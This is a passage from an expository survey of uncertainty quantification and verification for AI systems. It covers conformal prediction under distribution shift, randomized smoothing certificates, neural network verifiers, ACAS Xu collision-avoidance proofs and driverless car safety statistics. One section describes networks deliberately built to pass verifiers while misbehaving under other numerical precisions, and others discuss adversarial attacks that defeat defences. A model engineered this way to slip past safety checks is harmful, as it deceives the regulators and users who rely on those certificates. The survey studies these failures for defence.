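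Another remedy is to avoid splitting the data. *Full* conformal prediction uses every labelled case both to fit the model and to set the threshold, but it has to refit the model for each possible label of each new case. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu reduce the computation by first ruling out unlikely labels with a faster conformal method that has an error rate of 0.5%. The error rates of the two stages add up, so if the total allowed is 10%, the second stage can have an error rate of 9.5%. The procedure takes about 30 milliseconds per image with 1,000 categories, and its coverage varies less between calibration samples than that of split methods.

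The guarantee also averages over inputs. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a model has memorised 90% of the cases it will be given and is useless on the rest. A method can then reach 90% coverage by covering every memorised case and missing all the others.

Without assumptions about the data, guaranteeing conditional coverage for every possible input generally makes the prediction sets too large to be useful. Calibrating a separate threshold for each group can guarantee coverage for a few groups chosen in advance. At 90% coverage, each group needs at least nine labelled cases to get a finite threshold, and many more to get a stable one.

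### Probabilities without a coverage proof

If a model's probabilities were exactly right for every patient, conformal prediction would be unnecessary. A doctor could list the diagnoses from most to least likely until their probabilities added up to at least 90%, and the list would have at least 90% coverage for every kind of patient. Temperature scaling and ensembles are meant to bring a model's probabilities closer to this ideal.

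Temperature scaling adjusts an over-confident model with a single number $T$. It replaces each probability $p_k$ with

$$\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}},$$

where the developer chooses the $T$ that best fits held-out data. With $T = 2$, patient A's probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5% become 63%, 22% and 15%. The order of the diagnoses stays the same, and a single number can't fix a model that is over-confident about some patients and under-confident about others.

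An ensemble is a group of models that differ in their random starting points or training samples. Averaging their predictions usually helps, and strong disagreement between them suggests that an input is unfamiliar. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) notes that ensembles tend to be good at ranking cases by certainty, but that their overall level of confidence is often wrong unless corrected.

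Conformal prediction can use either method's probabilities as its input. A popular score, *adaptive prediction sets*, adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one. Calibration then finds the total needed in practice for 90% coverage, which may be 98% if the model is over-confident. In ordinary conditions, a developer can therefore have both better probabilities and a proof of coverage. It is harder to decide which to rely on when conditions change.

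### How far coverage fell during the pandemic

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured this on business records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The models predicted eight details of supply-chain orders, such as the payment terms or the sales office responsible. Lee trained them on orders from before February 2020, calibrated 90% prediction sets on orders from February to July, and tested the sets on later orders. The figures are averages over 50 training runs.

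| What the model predicts | Possible answers | Coverage, February to July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Delivery terms, single item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Delivery terms, whole order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
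| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The calibration sets had at least 35,000 orders each, so bad luck in sampling can't explain the losses. The sales-group sets were already below target before July. Drift is a more likely cause than the large number of possible answers, which is Lee's explanation, because the conformal guarantee holds for any number of answers. Calibration used the first half of the February-to-July orders and the check used the second half, so the orders could have changed in between.

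In the three worst tasks, the prediction sets got smaller as coverage collapsed. The models were assigning high probability to wrong answers, so anyone who took a small set as a sign of certainty would have trusted the predictions more as they became less reliable.

Standard tests for distribution shift gave no useful warning of lost coverage. They detected a shift in all eight tasks, including the one that lost almost no coverage, and the size of the measured shift was nearly unrelated to the size of the loss. A model's dependence on its most important input was a better predictor. That input's share of total importance had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. In two of the three worst tasks, the input was a document number, and almost none of the numbers in the test data had appeared in the training data.

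Document numbers are new in any period, so a model that relies on them is fragile even without a pandemic. But the events of 2020 probably caused most of the losses, which were 6 to 143 times smaller when Lee repeated the exercise with data from 2018 and 2019. Lee suggests treating a model as vulnerable if one input accounts for more than 40% of the importance. This heuristic is uncertain, because Lee derived it from these eight tasks and it worked much less well for neural networks than for the decision-tree models in the main study.

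*Adaptive conformal inference* corrects coverage by adjusting the threshold as the true answers become known. In the three worst tasks, it raised coverage by 48 to 72 percentage points. But the sets for the sales group then included 74% to 89% of all 459 possible answers, too many to help anyone choose between them. Retraining every quarter raised coverage by 19 points for shipping conditions and 2 points for sales groups.

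### When the average hides the worst categories

A modest loss of average coverage can also hide severe failures. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, three families of vision-language model. These models match images to written descriptions, so they can sort pictures into categories without specific training on them. Sharma and Dutta calibrated 90% prediction sets on 25,000 photographs from 1,000 categories, then tested the sets on sketches of the same things.

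Average coverage was about 86% for all three models, but it was below 70% in 10% to 12% of the categories, and in the worst category no set contained the right answer. With 50 sketches per category, almost no category would fall below 70% by chance if true coverage were 90% everywhere.

Even before the shift, on new photographs where the guarantee held, the worst category had only about 20% coverage. Calibrating a separate threshold for each category raised this to more than 50%, but the new thresholds helped little with sketches, because different categories were difficult there. A category's coverage in photographs was almost useless for predicting its coverage in sketches. None of the measures Sharma and Dutta tried would have let a developer identify the failing categories without labelled sketches.

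The next table gives their results for CLIP with several repairs.

| Method | What it needs from the new data | Average coverage | Coverage of worst category | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | Nothing | 86% | 0% | 27 |
| Separate thresholds, set on photographs | Nothing | 87% | 0% | 45 |
| Conf-OT, which realigns the model's scores | Unlabelled sketches | 90% | 0% | 28 |
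| Separate thresholds, set on sketches | Labelled sketches | 91% | 75% | 39 |

Conf-OT restored average coverage almost exactly but did not improve coverage of the worst category, so a developer who monitored only the average would have considered the problem solved. Only labelled sketches improved the worst category. The remaining gap between 75% and 90% is probably less serious than it looks, since the lowest of 1,000 noisy figures will be well below the average even if every category has the right coverage. But this improvement requires many labels. With 15 labelled sketches per category, or 15,000 in all, coverage of the worst category reached only about 53%.

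Larger models didn't help much either. The largest SigLIP model classified 73% of the sketches correctly, compared with 48% for the smallest CLIP model, but 11% of its categories still had less than 70% coverage. Asking for 99.9% coverage instead of 90% raised coverage of CLIP's worst category to 31%, but the prediction sets then listed 453 of the 1,000 categories.

A simpler option is to let the model answer only when its prediction set is small. When CLIP abstained on every image whose set had more than five labels, it answered 47% of the time, with 88% coverage and an average of 2.3 labels per set. Coverage on the answered images isn't guaranteed, because the model's own output determines which images it answers. Someone else also has to handle the other 53%. This may still be the most practical of these options for a hospital with enough staff.

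### A heuristic that widens its intervals on unfamiliar inputs

These failures suggest that a method with good conditional coverage might hold up better under a shift than one with a proof about averages. Azizi and colleagues designed CLEAR with this in mind. It gives intervals for numerical predictions, such as house prices, and builds them from two sources of uncertainty:

$$\text{prediction} \pm (\gamma_1 \times \text{noise} + \gamma_2 \times \text{disagreement}).$$

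The noise term estimates how much outcomes vary between similar cases, and the disagreement term measures how far apart the predictions of an ensemble's members are. Disagreement usually grows where training data is scarce, so the intervals widen there. CLEAR tries about 4,000 ratios of $\gamma_2$ to $\gamma_1$. For each ratio, it sets the width to reach the nominal coverage on held-out data. It then keeps the ratio with the best interval score. Because it uses the same data to choose the ratio and set the width, the usual conformal proof doesn't apply.

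In the simulations, Azizi and colleagues drew inputs from a bell curve, so most fell near the center, and measured coverage at increasing distances from the center. Two conformal methods reached their 90% target near the center but fell below it further out, while CLEAR stayed close to 90% throughout. In one simulation, the simplest conformal method covered at most about 70% of outcomes for inputs more than two standard deviations from the center. Such inputs were about 5% of the data, so they barely affected average coverage. If the data shifted so that they made up half of all cases, overall coverage would fall to about 80%.

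This is good evidence that the conformal guarantee can fail badly under a shift where a heuristic still works, but it comes from simulated data with smooth relationships. The evidence from real data, house sales in Ames, Iowa, split by date, is weaker. CLEAR covered 88% or 89% of prices in the four versions of the test, and the standard conformal method covered 88% to 90%. These results don't support Azizi and colleagues' claim that CLEAR also had better coverage than the conformal methods on this data. CLEAR's advantage was narrower intervals. With only a fifth of the training data, their average width was about \$59,000, compared with \$73,000 for the standard method.

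On 17 other datasets without a deliberate shift, CLEAR's coverage stayed close to the nominal 95%. A standard conformal method produced intervals that were 28% wider than CLEAR's on average. A conformal method that used CLEAR's improved noise estimate produced intervals only 3% wider, so most of the gain came from that estimate.

Azizi and colleagues also describe a version of CLEAR that restores the conformal guarantee by choosing the ratio on one half of the held-out data and setting the width on the other half. In one set of tests, its intervals differed in width from the original version's by at most about 5% on every dataset at equal coverage. For a developer with enough data, this version seems the better choice, because its coverage is proven under ordinary conditions and it should adapt to unfamiliar inputs in much the same way.

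### Repairs and what they cost

A developer who can label some cases from the new population can recalibrate on them, which restores average coverage there. To improve conditional coverage as well, Zhou and colleagues use part of the new labels to train an *audit model*, which predicts whether the old model is right about a given input. If the old model diagnoses a tumor and the audit model estimates a 70% chance that this is right, the method uses probabilities of 70% for a tumor and 30% for no tumor. It then calibrates conformal sets on the rest of the new labels, so the guarantee of average coverage holds for the new population.

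The experiment used tissue images, with a model trained at one hospital and a new population in which 10% of the images came from another hospital. Ordinary recalibration reached 90% coverage overall but fell well short on images where the old model was unreliable. Temperature scaling before calibration didn't fix this, and retraining the model on the new data gave overly large sets. The audited sets had better coverage on the difficult images and were about the same size on average as the ordinary sets, because they were larger only where the old model was likely to be wrong.

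A second version of the method guarantees coverage separately for inputs that the audit model rates as reliable and unreliable. How much this guarantees for inputs that really are unreliable depends on the audit model's accuracy. If $m$ is the share of all cases that the audit model puts in the wrong group and $g$ is the true size of the group, coverage in that group is at least

$$1-\alpha-\frac{(1+\alpha)\,m}{g}.$$

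If $\alpha$ = 10%, a group makes up 10% of cases, and the audit model misplaces 2% of all cases, the group's guaranteed coverage drops from 90% to 68%. Small groups are therefore the hardest to protect, even when the audit model is fairly accurate.

A developer who has no new labels can use the model's own predictions as labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) shows why the simplest version fails. The predicted label always has the lowest score, so the threshold is too low, and with the paper's score function the sets contain at most one label. Coverage then can't exceed the model's accuracy. The paper's improved version keeps the model's label when the model is confident and substitutes a random label when it isn't. Random labels tend to have higher scores, which raises the threshold and enlarges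 the sets.

The table gives coverage and average set size for their strongest shifts, which changed the images' appearance and added noise. The target coverage was 80%.

| Images | Possible labels | Calibrated on the original data | Pseudo-calibrated on the new data | Calibrated on true labels from the new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 24%, 0.4 labels | 53%, 2.3 labels | 80%, 5.5 labels |
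| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 30%, 0.8 labels | 78%, 4.8 labels | 80%, 5.1 labels |
| Objects (CIFAR-100) | 100 | 56%, 5.0 labels | 86%, 24.6 labels | 80%, 17.1 labels |

The method helped in every case, but it fell far short of the target on digits and overshot it on CIFAR-100. Its proof establishes only a lower limit on coverage, which falls below the nominal level as the model's errors on the original data and the size of the shift increase. A developer who knew only that coverage might be between 53% and 86% would have little use for sets with a nominal level of 80%.

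The last column shows that most of the increase in set size is unavoidable. Even with true labels, 80% coverage on the noisy CIFAR-100 images takes 17 labels per image, because the model can no longer distinguish the objects. Recalibration makes the sets large enough to reflect this uncertainty, but shrinking them again requires a better model.

### Do prediction sets help people decide?

Coverage is only useful if it leads to better decisions. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares prediction sets with calibrated probabilities as decision support and finds the value of sets much harder to establish. Someone with calibrated probabilities can weigh each outcome by its likelihood and choose the action with the best expected result. A set leaves out the likelihoods, and its coverage guarantee has no clear connection to the person's goals.

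For example, suppose a biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of cancer is above 40%. One patient has a 65% chance of cancer and a 35% chance of a harmless cyst, and another has the reverse. With the 30% cutoff from the earlier example, both patients get the same set, "cancer or cyst", but only the first should have the biopsy. The 80% coverage doesn't help distinguish them, because it is an average over all patients.

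The argument is convincing if the probabilities are calibrated for every outcome that matters, which is easier to check for two outcomes than for a thousand. Calibration, like coverage, is an average, but over a narrower group, the patients who received the same probability. Both can fail when the data distribution shifts. Even so, a developer who has good probabilities has little reason to hide them, and a display could show them alongside the prediction set.

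In experiments, prediction sets have helped people make more accurate decisions, although the results depend on what the sets are compared with. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial in which people classified images, emotions in short texts, and names. Some participants received conformal sets, which are larger when the model is less certain, and others received sets of a fixed size with the same coverage. Participants were more accurate with the conformal sets. Since coverage was equal, the benefit must have come from the varying size, which gives people a shorter list in easy cases and lets them see which cases are hard. The trial doesn't show whether sets are better than calibrated probabilities, which also let people see which cases are hard.

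*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) describes a large online experiment that compared prediction sets with the model's single best guess and with a fixed number of top guesses. On easy images, people with prediction sets were no more accurate than the others and sometimes less accurate. The sets helped most on images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were small. This is a problem for anyone relying on the coverage guarantee, which is least likely to hold for such images.

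*Designing Decision Support Systems using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) reports a study in which 2,751 participants used prediction sets to label images. Participants did better when they had to choose a label from the set than when they could also choose one outside it, apparently because they overrode good advice more often than they corrected bad advice.

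But if people must choose from the set, their accuracy can't exceed its coverage, because they can't pick a correct answer that isn't there. Under the conditions of the COVID-19 study, staff who had to choose payment terms from the model's sets would have been right at most 14% of the time, however well they knew the customer. A rule that improves accuracy in a stable setting could therefore severely reduce it after a shift, unless people can choose an answer outside the set when they have strong evidence against the set.

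Equal coverage for different groups doesn't ensure equal benefit either. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2025), Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues gave people prediction sets with the same coverage for each group. People's accuracy then differed more between groups than it did with ordinary marginal coverage. A method can raise coverage in a difficult group only by enlarging its sets, and larger sets are less helpful. Making set sizes more equal instead led to smaller differences in accuracy. Conditional coverage is still the right goal for a gate or an automatic safeguard, but when a person makes the final decision, set size matters too.

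### The case for sets when the decision-maker is risk-averse

The biopsy example assumes that the decision-maker wants the best result on average. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, consider someone who instead wants a result they can count on. This person seeks the highest level of benefit that they will reach with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$, a quantity known in finance as *value at risk*. Kiyani and colleagues prove that prediction sets are the optimal form of advice for such a person. The best way to use a set $C(x)$ is to choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad:

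$$\max_{a}\ \min_{y \in C(x)} u(a,y),$$

where $u(a,y)$ is the benefit of action $a$ if the truth is $y$.

A person who wants a level of benefit guaranteed 90% of the time loses nothing by working with prediction sets. If a set contains the truth 90% of the time, the person will get its worst-case benefit or better at least 90% of the time. Conversely, any strategy that guarantees some level of benefit 90% of the time defines a set with 90% coverage, made up of the outcomes where the benefit reaches that level.

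Suppose a patient has a 69% chance of pneumonia and a 31% chance of heart failure. An 80% prediction set with the 30% cutoff includes both. The doctor can send the patient home with antibiotics or admit them for tests.

| Action | Benefit if pneumonia | Benefit if heart failure | Expected benefit | Worst benefit in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics at home | 100 | 40 | 81 | 40 |
| Hospital admission | 70 | 65 | 68 | 65 |

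A doctor who maximises the expected benefit prescribes antibiotics, and one who follows Kiyani and colleagues' rule admits the patient. This doesn't contradict Hullman and colleagues, because the two doctors have different goals. Kiyani and colleagues build their prediction set from the model's probabilities and the benefits of each action, to make it as useful as possible for the particular decision. A standard set designed only to be short has the same coverage but may lead to a worse guaranteed benefit, so the result doesn't favor every kind of prediction set.

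This kind of risk aversion has a serious limitation in safety-critical work, because it takes no account of how bad the outcomes outside the set are. Patient B in the earlier example has a 15% chance of a lung clot, which can be fatal, but the 80% set lists only pneumonia and heart failure. A doctor who considers only that set will give the clot no weight, while one who uses the probabilities will see a strong reason for more tests. Raising the coverage to 90% brings the clot into the set, but some rarer disaster will always be outside it unless the set includes everything. When the worst outcomes are rare and catastrophic, a calibrated estimate of their probability is therefore more useful than a set that leaves them out, provided the estimate is reliable at such low probabilities.

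## Proofs and stress tests for neural networks

The coverage guarantee for prediction sets assumes that new cases resemble old ones, and an attacker can break that assumption. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make an image classifier give a wrong answer. A low error rate on random images is little protection against someone who searches for such a change.

Developers can use a heuristic to judge a model's resistance to changes in its input, attacking it with the best methods available and counting how often it still answers correctly. For a guarantee, they can prove that no change within a stated limit alters its answer. Researchers have also tried to prove the safety of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose wrong answers could cause a crash.

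### A certificate from a noisy vote

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a way to turn any image classifier into one that provably resists small changes to an image. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the original classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the malicious change, so the change can affect only a limited share of the answers.

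The method measures a change by its *L2 distance*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning label would get at least a share $p$ of the votes from all possible noisy copies, no change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. The proof considers the most fragile classifier that could have produced the same vote. Against that classifier, a change of size $d$ lowers the winning share to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $d = R$.

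Nobody can run the classifier on every possible noisy copy, so Cohen and colleagues estimate $p$ from a sample. They use 100 copies to guess the winning label, then count how many of 100,000 new copies get that label and take the exact interval's lower limit at 99.9% confidence. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 90,000 of the new copies are labelled "cat", the lower limit is 89.7%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.897)$ is 1.265, and the certified radius is 0.63. An attacker could change 100 pixel values by 16 levels out of 255 each, and the smoothed classifier would still label the image "cat". With this many copies, the exact interval's conservatism barely reduces the radius, and Wilson's lower limit gives the same value to two decimal places.

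The sample size limits the radius the method can certify. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same label, the radius would be only 1.9. With 10,000 copies, it would be 1.6. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test on 10,000 images could produce ten false certificates on average.

In 2019, certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies of the photograph, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. The best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 classified 49% of images correctly with a certificate of at least that radius, a measure called certified accuracy. For a radius of 3, the best certified accuracy was 12%. More noise allowed larger certificates but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%.

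### How a verifier proves a property

Unlike smoothing, which needs only the classifier's predictions, a *verifier* uses the network's weights to prove a property for every input in a region, without sampling. Many of the networks it handles consist of neurons that output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive, and zero otherwise.

A simple example is a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two neurons. The first neuron outputs $x$ when $x$ is positive, the second outputs $-x$ when $x$ is negative, and the network adds the two outputs. The verifier has to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

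1. It calculates limits for each neuron. Both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the total lies between 0 and 2, which isn't enough for a proof.
2. It splits the inputs at zero. In each half, one neuron outputs 0 and the other at most 1, so the total is at most 1 and the property holds.

The first step alone is a guaranteed-conservative method, which never proves a false property but often fails to prove a true one. With enough time to keep splitting, the verifier can prove or disprove every property of a network like this. But each neuron can be on or off, so a network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, and in practice the verifier sometimes runs out of time.

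*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) explains that ACAS Xu's original controller looked up its advice in tables of over 2 gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers. Forty-five networks of 300 neurons each replaced the tables and take up about 3 megabytes in total. They use the distance, direction and speeds of the two aircraft to choose one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. Researchers check, for example, that the system commands a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

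Verifiers have become much faster at such checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu properties with a time limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. A deliberately simple tool that calculated bounds without splitting proved only 54.

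The heuristic SobolBox also did well. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. It found 42 of the 47 violations and correctly reported that 115 of the true properties held, with no wrong answers. Its only two penalties in the competition's main track came on image-generating networks, where it apparently accepted two false properties. But ACAS Xu's networks have only five inputs, so sampling covers the possibilities well, whereas a small photograph has thousands of inputs.

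### Proved accuracy and accuracy under attack

For images, the most useful comparison is on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories, where each color value can change by up to 8 levels out of 255. The main heuristic defence is *adversarial training*, which adds attacked images to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 such models from a public leaderboard, with entries up to 2024. The leaderboard tests every model with the same four strong attacks. For guaranteed methods, Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that one of the organisers trained to be easy to verify. The leading verifier had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images.

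| | Best adversarially trained model | Best certified network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 93.6% | 57.2% |
| Correct under attack | 75.3% under the four attacks | At most 36.8% under the worst possible attack |
| Proved correct for every allowed change | No proof | 35.5% |

The proof is only slightly conservative here. The verifier ran out of time on just 1.3% of the images, so the certified network's true accuracy under the worst possible attack is between 35.5% and 36.8%. The 40-point gap arises mainly because networks that are easy to verify are poor classifiers. The certified network misclassifies 43% of unaltered images, more than the 25% that the other model misclassifies under attack.

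This makes the certified network hard to justify on expected harm. Even if every attack on the adversarially trained model succeeded, that model would make fewer mistakes than the certified network unless attackers had altered more than half of all images. If a mistake on an attacked image were ten times as harmful as an ordinary one, the break-even share would fall to about 9%. Certified networks compare better when attackers are limited to smaller changes. With a limit of 2 levels, the best certified network classifies 83.5% of unaltered images correctly and provably resists attack on 66.0%, and the break-even share is about 13% even if all mistakes are equally harmful.

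Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel's 98 models for this size of change were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on such images than ordinary models of the same or similar design. The most robust one was 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier.

The argument for proofs is that heuristic defences have often failed. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on a model's true resistance, because a better attack could lower it. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that stronger attacks had broken many published defences, citing four papers from 2017 and 2018. In one of these, Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting altered images.

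The ten failures show that developers' own attacks can greatly overstate a defence's strength, so a deployment gate should give little weight to a test that only the developer has run. They don't give a failure rate, because we don't know how many defences survived. The leaderboard's standard attacks are better evidence, and adversarial training has held up better than most defences. Cohen and colleagues considered it the most successful heuristic defence, and seven years later Bunzel describes it as the most widely studied one. Nobody has proved how much of the best model's 75.3% would remain under a new kind of attack.

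### Changes the proofs leave out

A certificate covers only the kind of change it is defined for. The smoothing certificate in the earlier example covers changes up to an L2 distance of 0.63. Changing all 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels moves it a distance of 1.74, so the certificate doesn't cover that change, even though each value barely changes.

Real disturbances are often very different. *Science of Safe AI* describes many robustness methods as working in "narrow and artificial threat models" and gives rain, fog and physical alterations to a scene as more realistic examples. One of the competition's more realistic tests moves a robot's camera, but by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. Another test uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits and checks that the classifier reads them all correctly.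 Slanting is a more natural change, but the test covers only the versions that the second network can generate.

In deployment, a certificate also shows only that the classifier's answer is stable. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign and gives the same answer for every nearby image, the mistake can be certified. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by checking answers against the test images' known labels, which images from a car's camera don't have.

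### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The number of parameters in a network, the adjustable numbers it learns, is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to settle. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its properties concern changes to a single pixel. The best tools settled 20 of 21 properties of image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, but those networks have only five inputs. For two classifiers with at most 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs, the best tool settled 80% of 200 properties.

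*Transformers*, the type of network behind current language models, are much harder to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes two simplified image transformers with two or three layers, at most 76,000 parameters and about 60% accuracy. The 2026 competition used networks of the same size. The small language model in the earlier experiment on high-confidence safety constraints had 1.5 billion parameters, about 20,000 times as many.

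One way around this limit is to verify a small part of a language system. The competition includes filters with about 4,000 parameters that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that the filter gives the right answer for every point in a box around the numbers for known rewordings. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and a new rewording can fall outside the box.

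Some tools switch to conformal prediction for networks that are too large to verify, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### When a verifier approves a false property

Most proofs concern an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers. Real computers round their results, so the order of the steps can matter. In standard double-precision arithmetic, a computer working from left to right gets 0 for $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, because rounding removes the 1, but gets 1 for $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that verifiers give no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks if they don't model such errors correctly.

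Many verifiers now allow for rounding, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this isn't enough if the network later runs on a different system. They built classifiers that behave normally in some computing environments and wrongly in others. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. All eight verifiers they examined failed at least two of four tests, approving networks that could misbehave under a different precision or order of calculation.

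These networks were deliberately built to fool verifiers, so the result doesn't show how often a proof about an honest developer's network is false. Rounding probably matters for an ordinary network only when an output is very close to the limit. But a regulator may have to certify a network from a developer who wants it to pass. Szász and colleagues suggest that proofs could hold in practice if the deployed system always calculates in the same way and the verifier follows exactly those steps. In that case, a certificate should name the hardware and software it applies to, and changing either would require a new certificate.

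Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition received at least one penalty for a wrong or unsupported answer. The winner received one, while a single tool received most of the 1,135 penalties. Its developer blamed a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples. Such an error could cause a false refusal but not a false approval. To catch false approvals, the 2025 competition included properties with hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof of them probably came from a bug.

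The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, received no penalties, although its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A clean record in a competition is encouraging, but it does not prove that the verifier is correct. The organisers' long-term goal is to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that users would no longer have to trust the verifier.

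### From one advisory to a whole encounter

All 186 ACAS Xu properties concern a single decision by a network, but an encounter between aircraft involves many decisions. The system issues an advisory, the aircraft turns, and a second later the system decides again from the new positions. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that a safety proof must therefore account for how the aircraft move. Researchers call this approach *closed-loop verification*.

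In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) attempted such a proof for all speeds and angles in the system's operating range. They started from every possible near-collision, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation. They then worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier positions from which the networks would have issued the advisory that step required. If this led back to a point where the aircraft were more than ten nautical miles apart, the system could allow a collision. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid to keep the number of cases finite, then replayed any collision they found on the original networks without rounding.

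They made the task easy for the system by assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies in a straight line at a constant speed. Their search still found collisions, usually within a minute. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

Bak and Tran proved safety under narrower conditions. One proof covers encounters in which the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Those speeds are close to or above the speed of sound, so the proof is irrelevant to most unmanned aircraft. Another proof took about a minute but covers only one pair of speeds, 200 feet per second for the system's own aircraft and 185 for the intruder. Both proofs apply only to a version of the system that rounds its inputs. They found a collision in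 the original system when its own aircraft flew at 964 feet per second.

They then compared their search with random simulation. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude as each other, each batch of 1.5 million simulations contained about 17 collisions. When the aircraft were climbing or descending towards each other, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch, so a developer who ran one batch would have about a 93% chance of seeing none. After seeing none, the developer could use the rule of three to calculate an upper bound of two collisions per million encounters. That bound would be correct, since the true rate in these simulations was about one in 20 million, but the developer wouldn't know that the system could cause a collision.

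The simulations and the search therefore have different uses. A regulator deciding whether the system makes flying safer overall needs the collision rate in realistic traffic, which a counterexample doesn't provide. Most of the simulated collisions involved a slow aircraft and a very fast intruder, and such encounters may be rare in practice. But an engineer can use a counterexample to fix the system. To address the first kind of collision they found, Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range so that it can command a turn earlier.

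Bak and Tran's proofs hold for encounters of any length, because the backward search continues until no earlier positions remain. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) also sets no time limit, but combines a proof about the aircraft's motion with verification of the network. The paper applies this method to networks for a related system that tells pilots to climb or descend, and finds them unsafe in level flight after at least six kinds of previous advisory.

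Bak and Tran also propose deploying the version of the system that rounds its inputs, since that is the version a proof would cover. This version would behave like a large lookup table and might perform slightly worse. Their method only has to run the network, so it works for networks of any size or design. However, the number of cases multiplies with each additional input, so the approach is practical for a controller with a handful of measurements but not for one that steers by camera.

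## Approving driverless cars

Nobody can check every situation a camera-steered car might meet the way Bak and Tran checked encounters between aircraft, so companies that put driverless cars on public roads needed other evidence. These cars are unusually well documented for AI systems that can kill people, because US regulators require crash reports and one operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage.

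### How far a car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They used the calculation behind the rule of three, with miles as the trials. Setting the chance of $n$ miles without a death to 5% at the human rate gives

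$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years.

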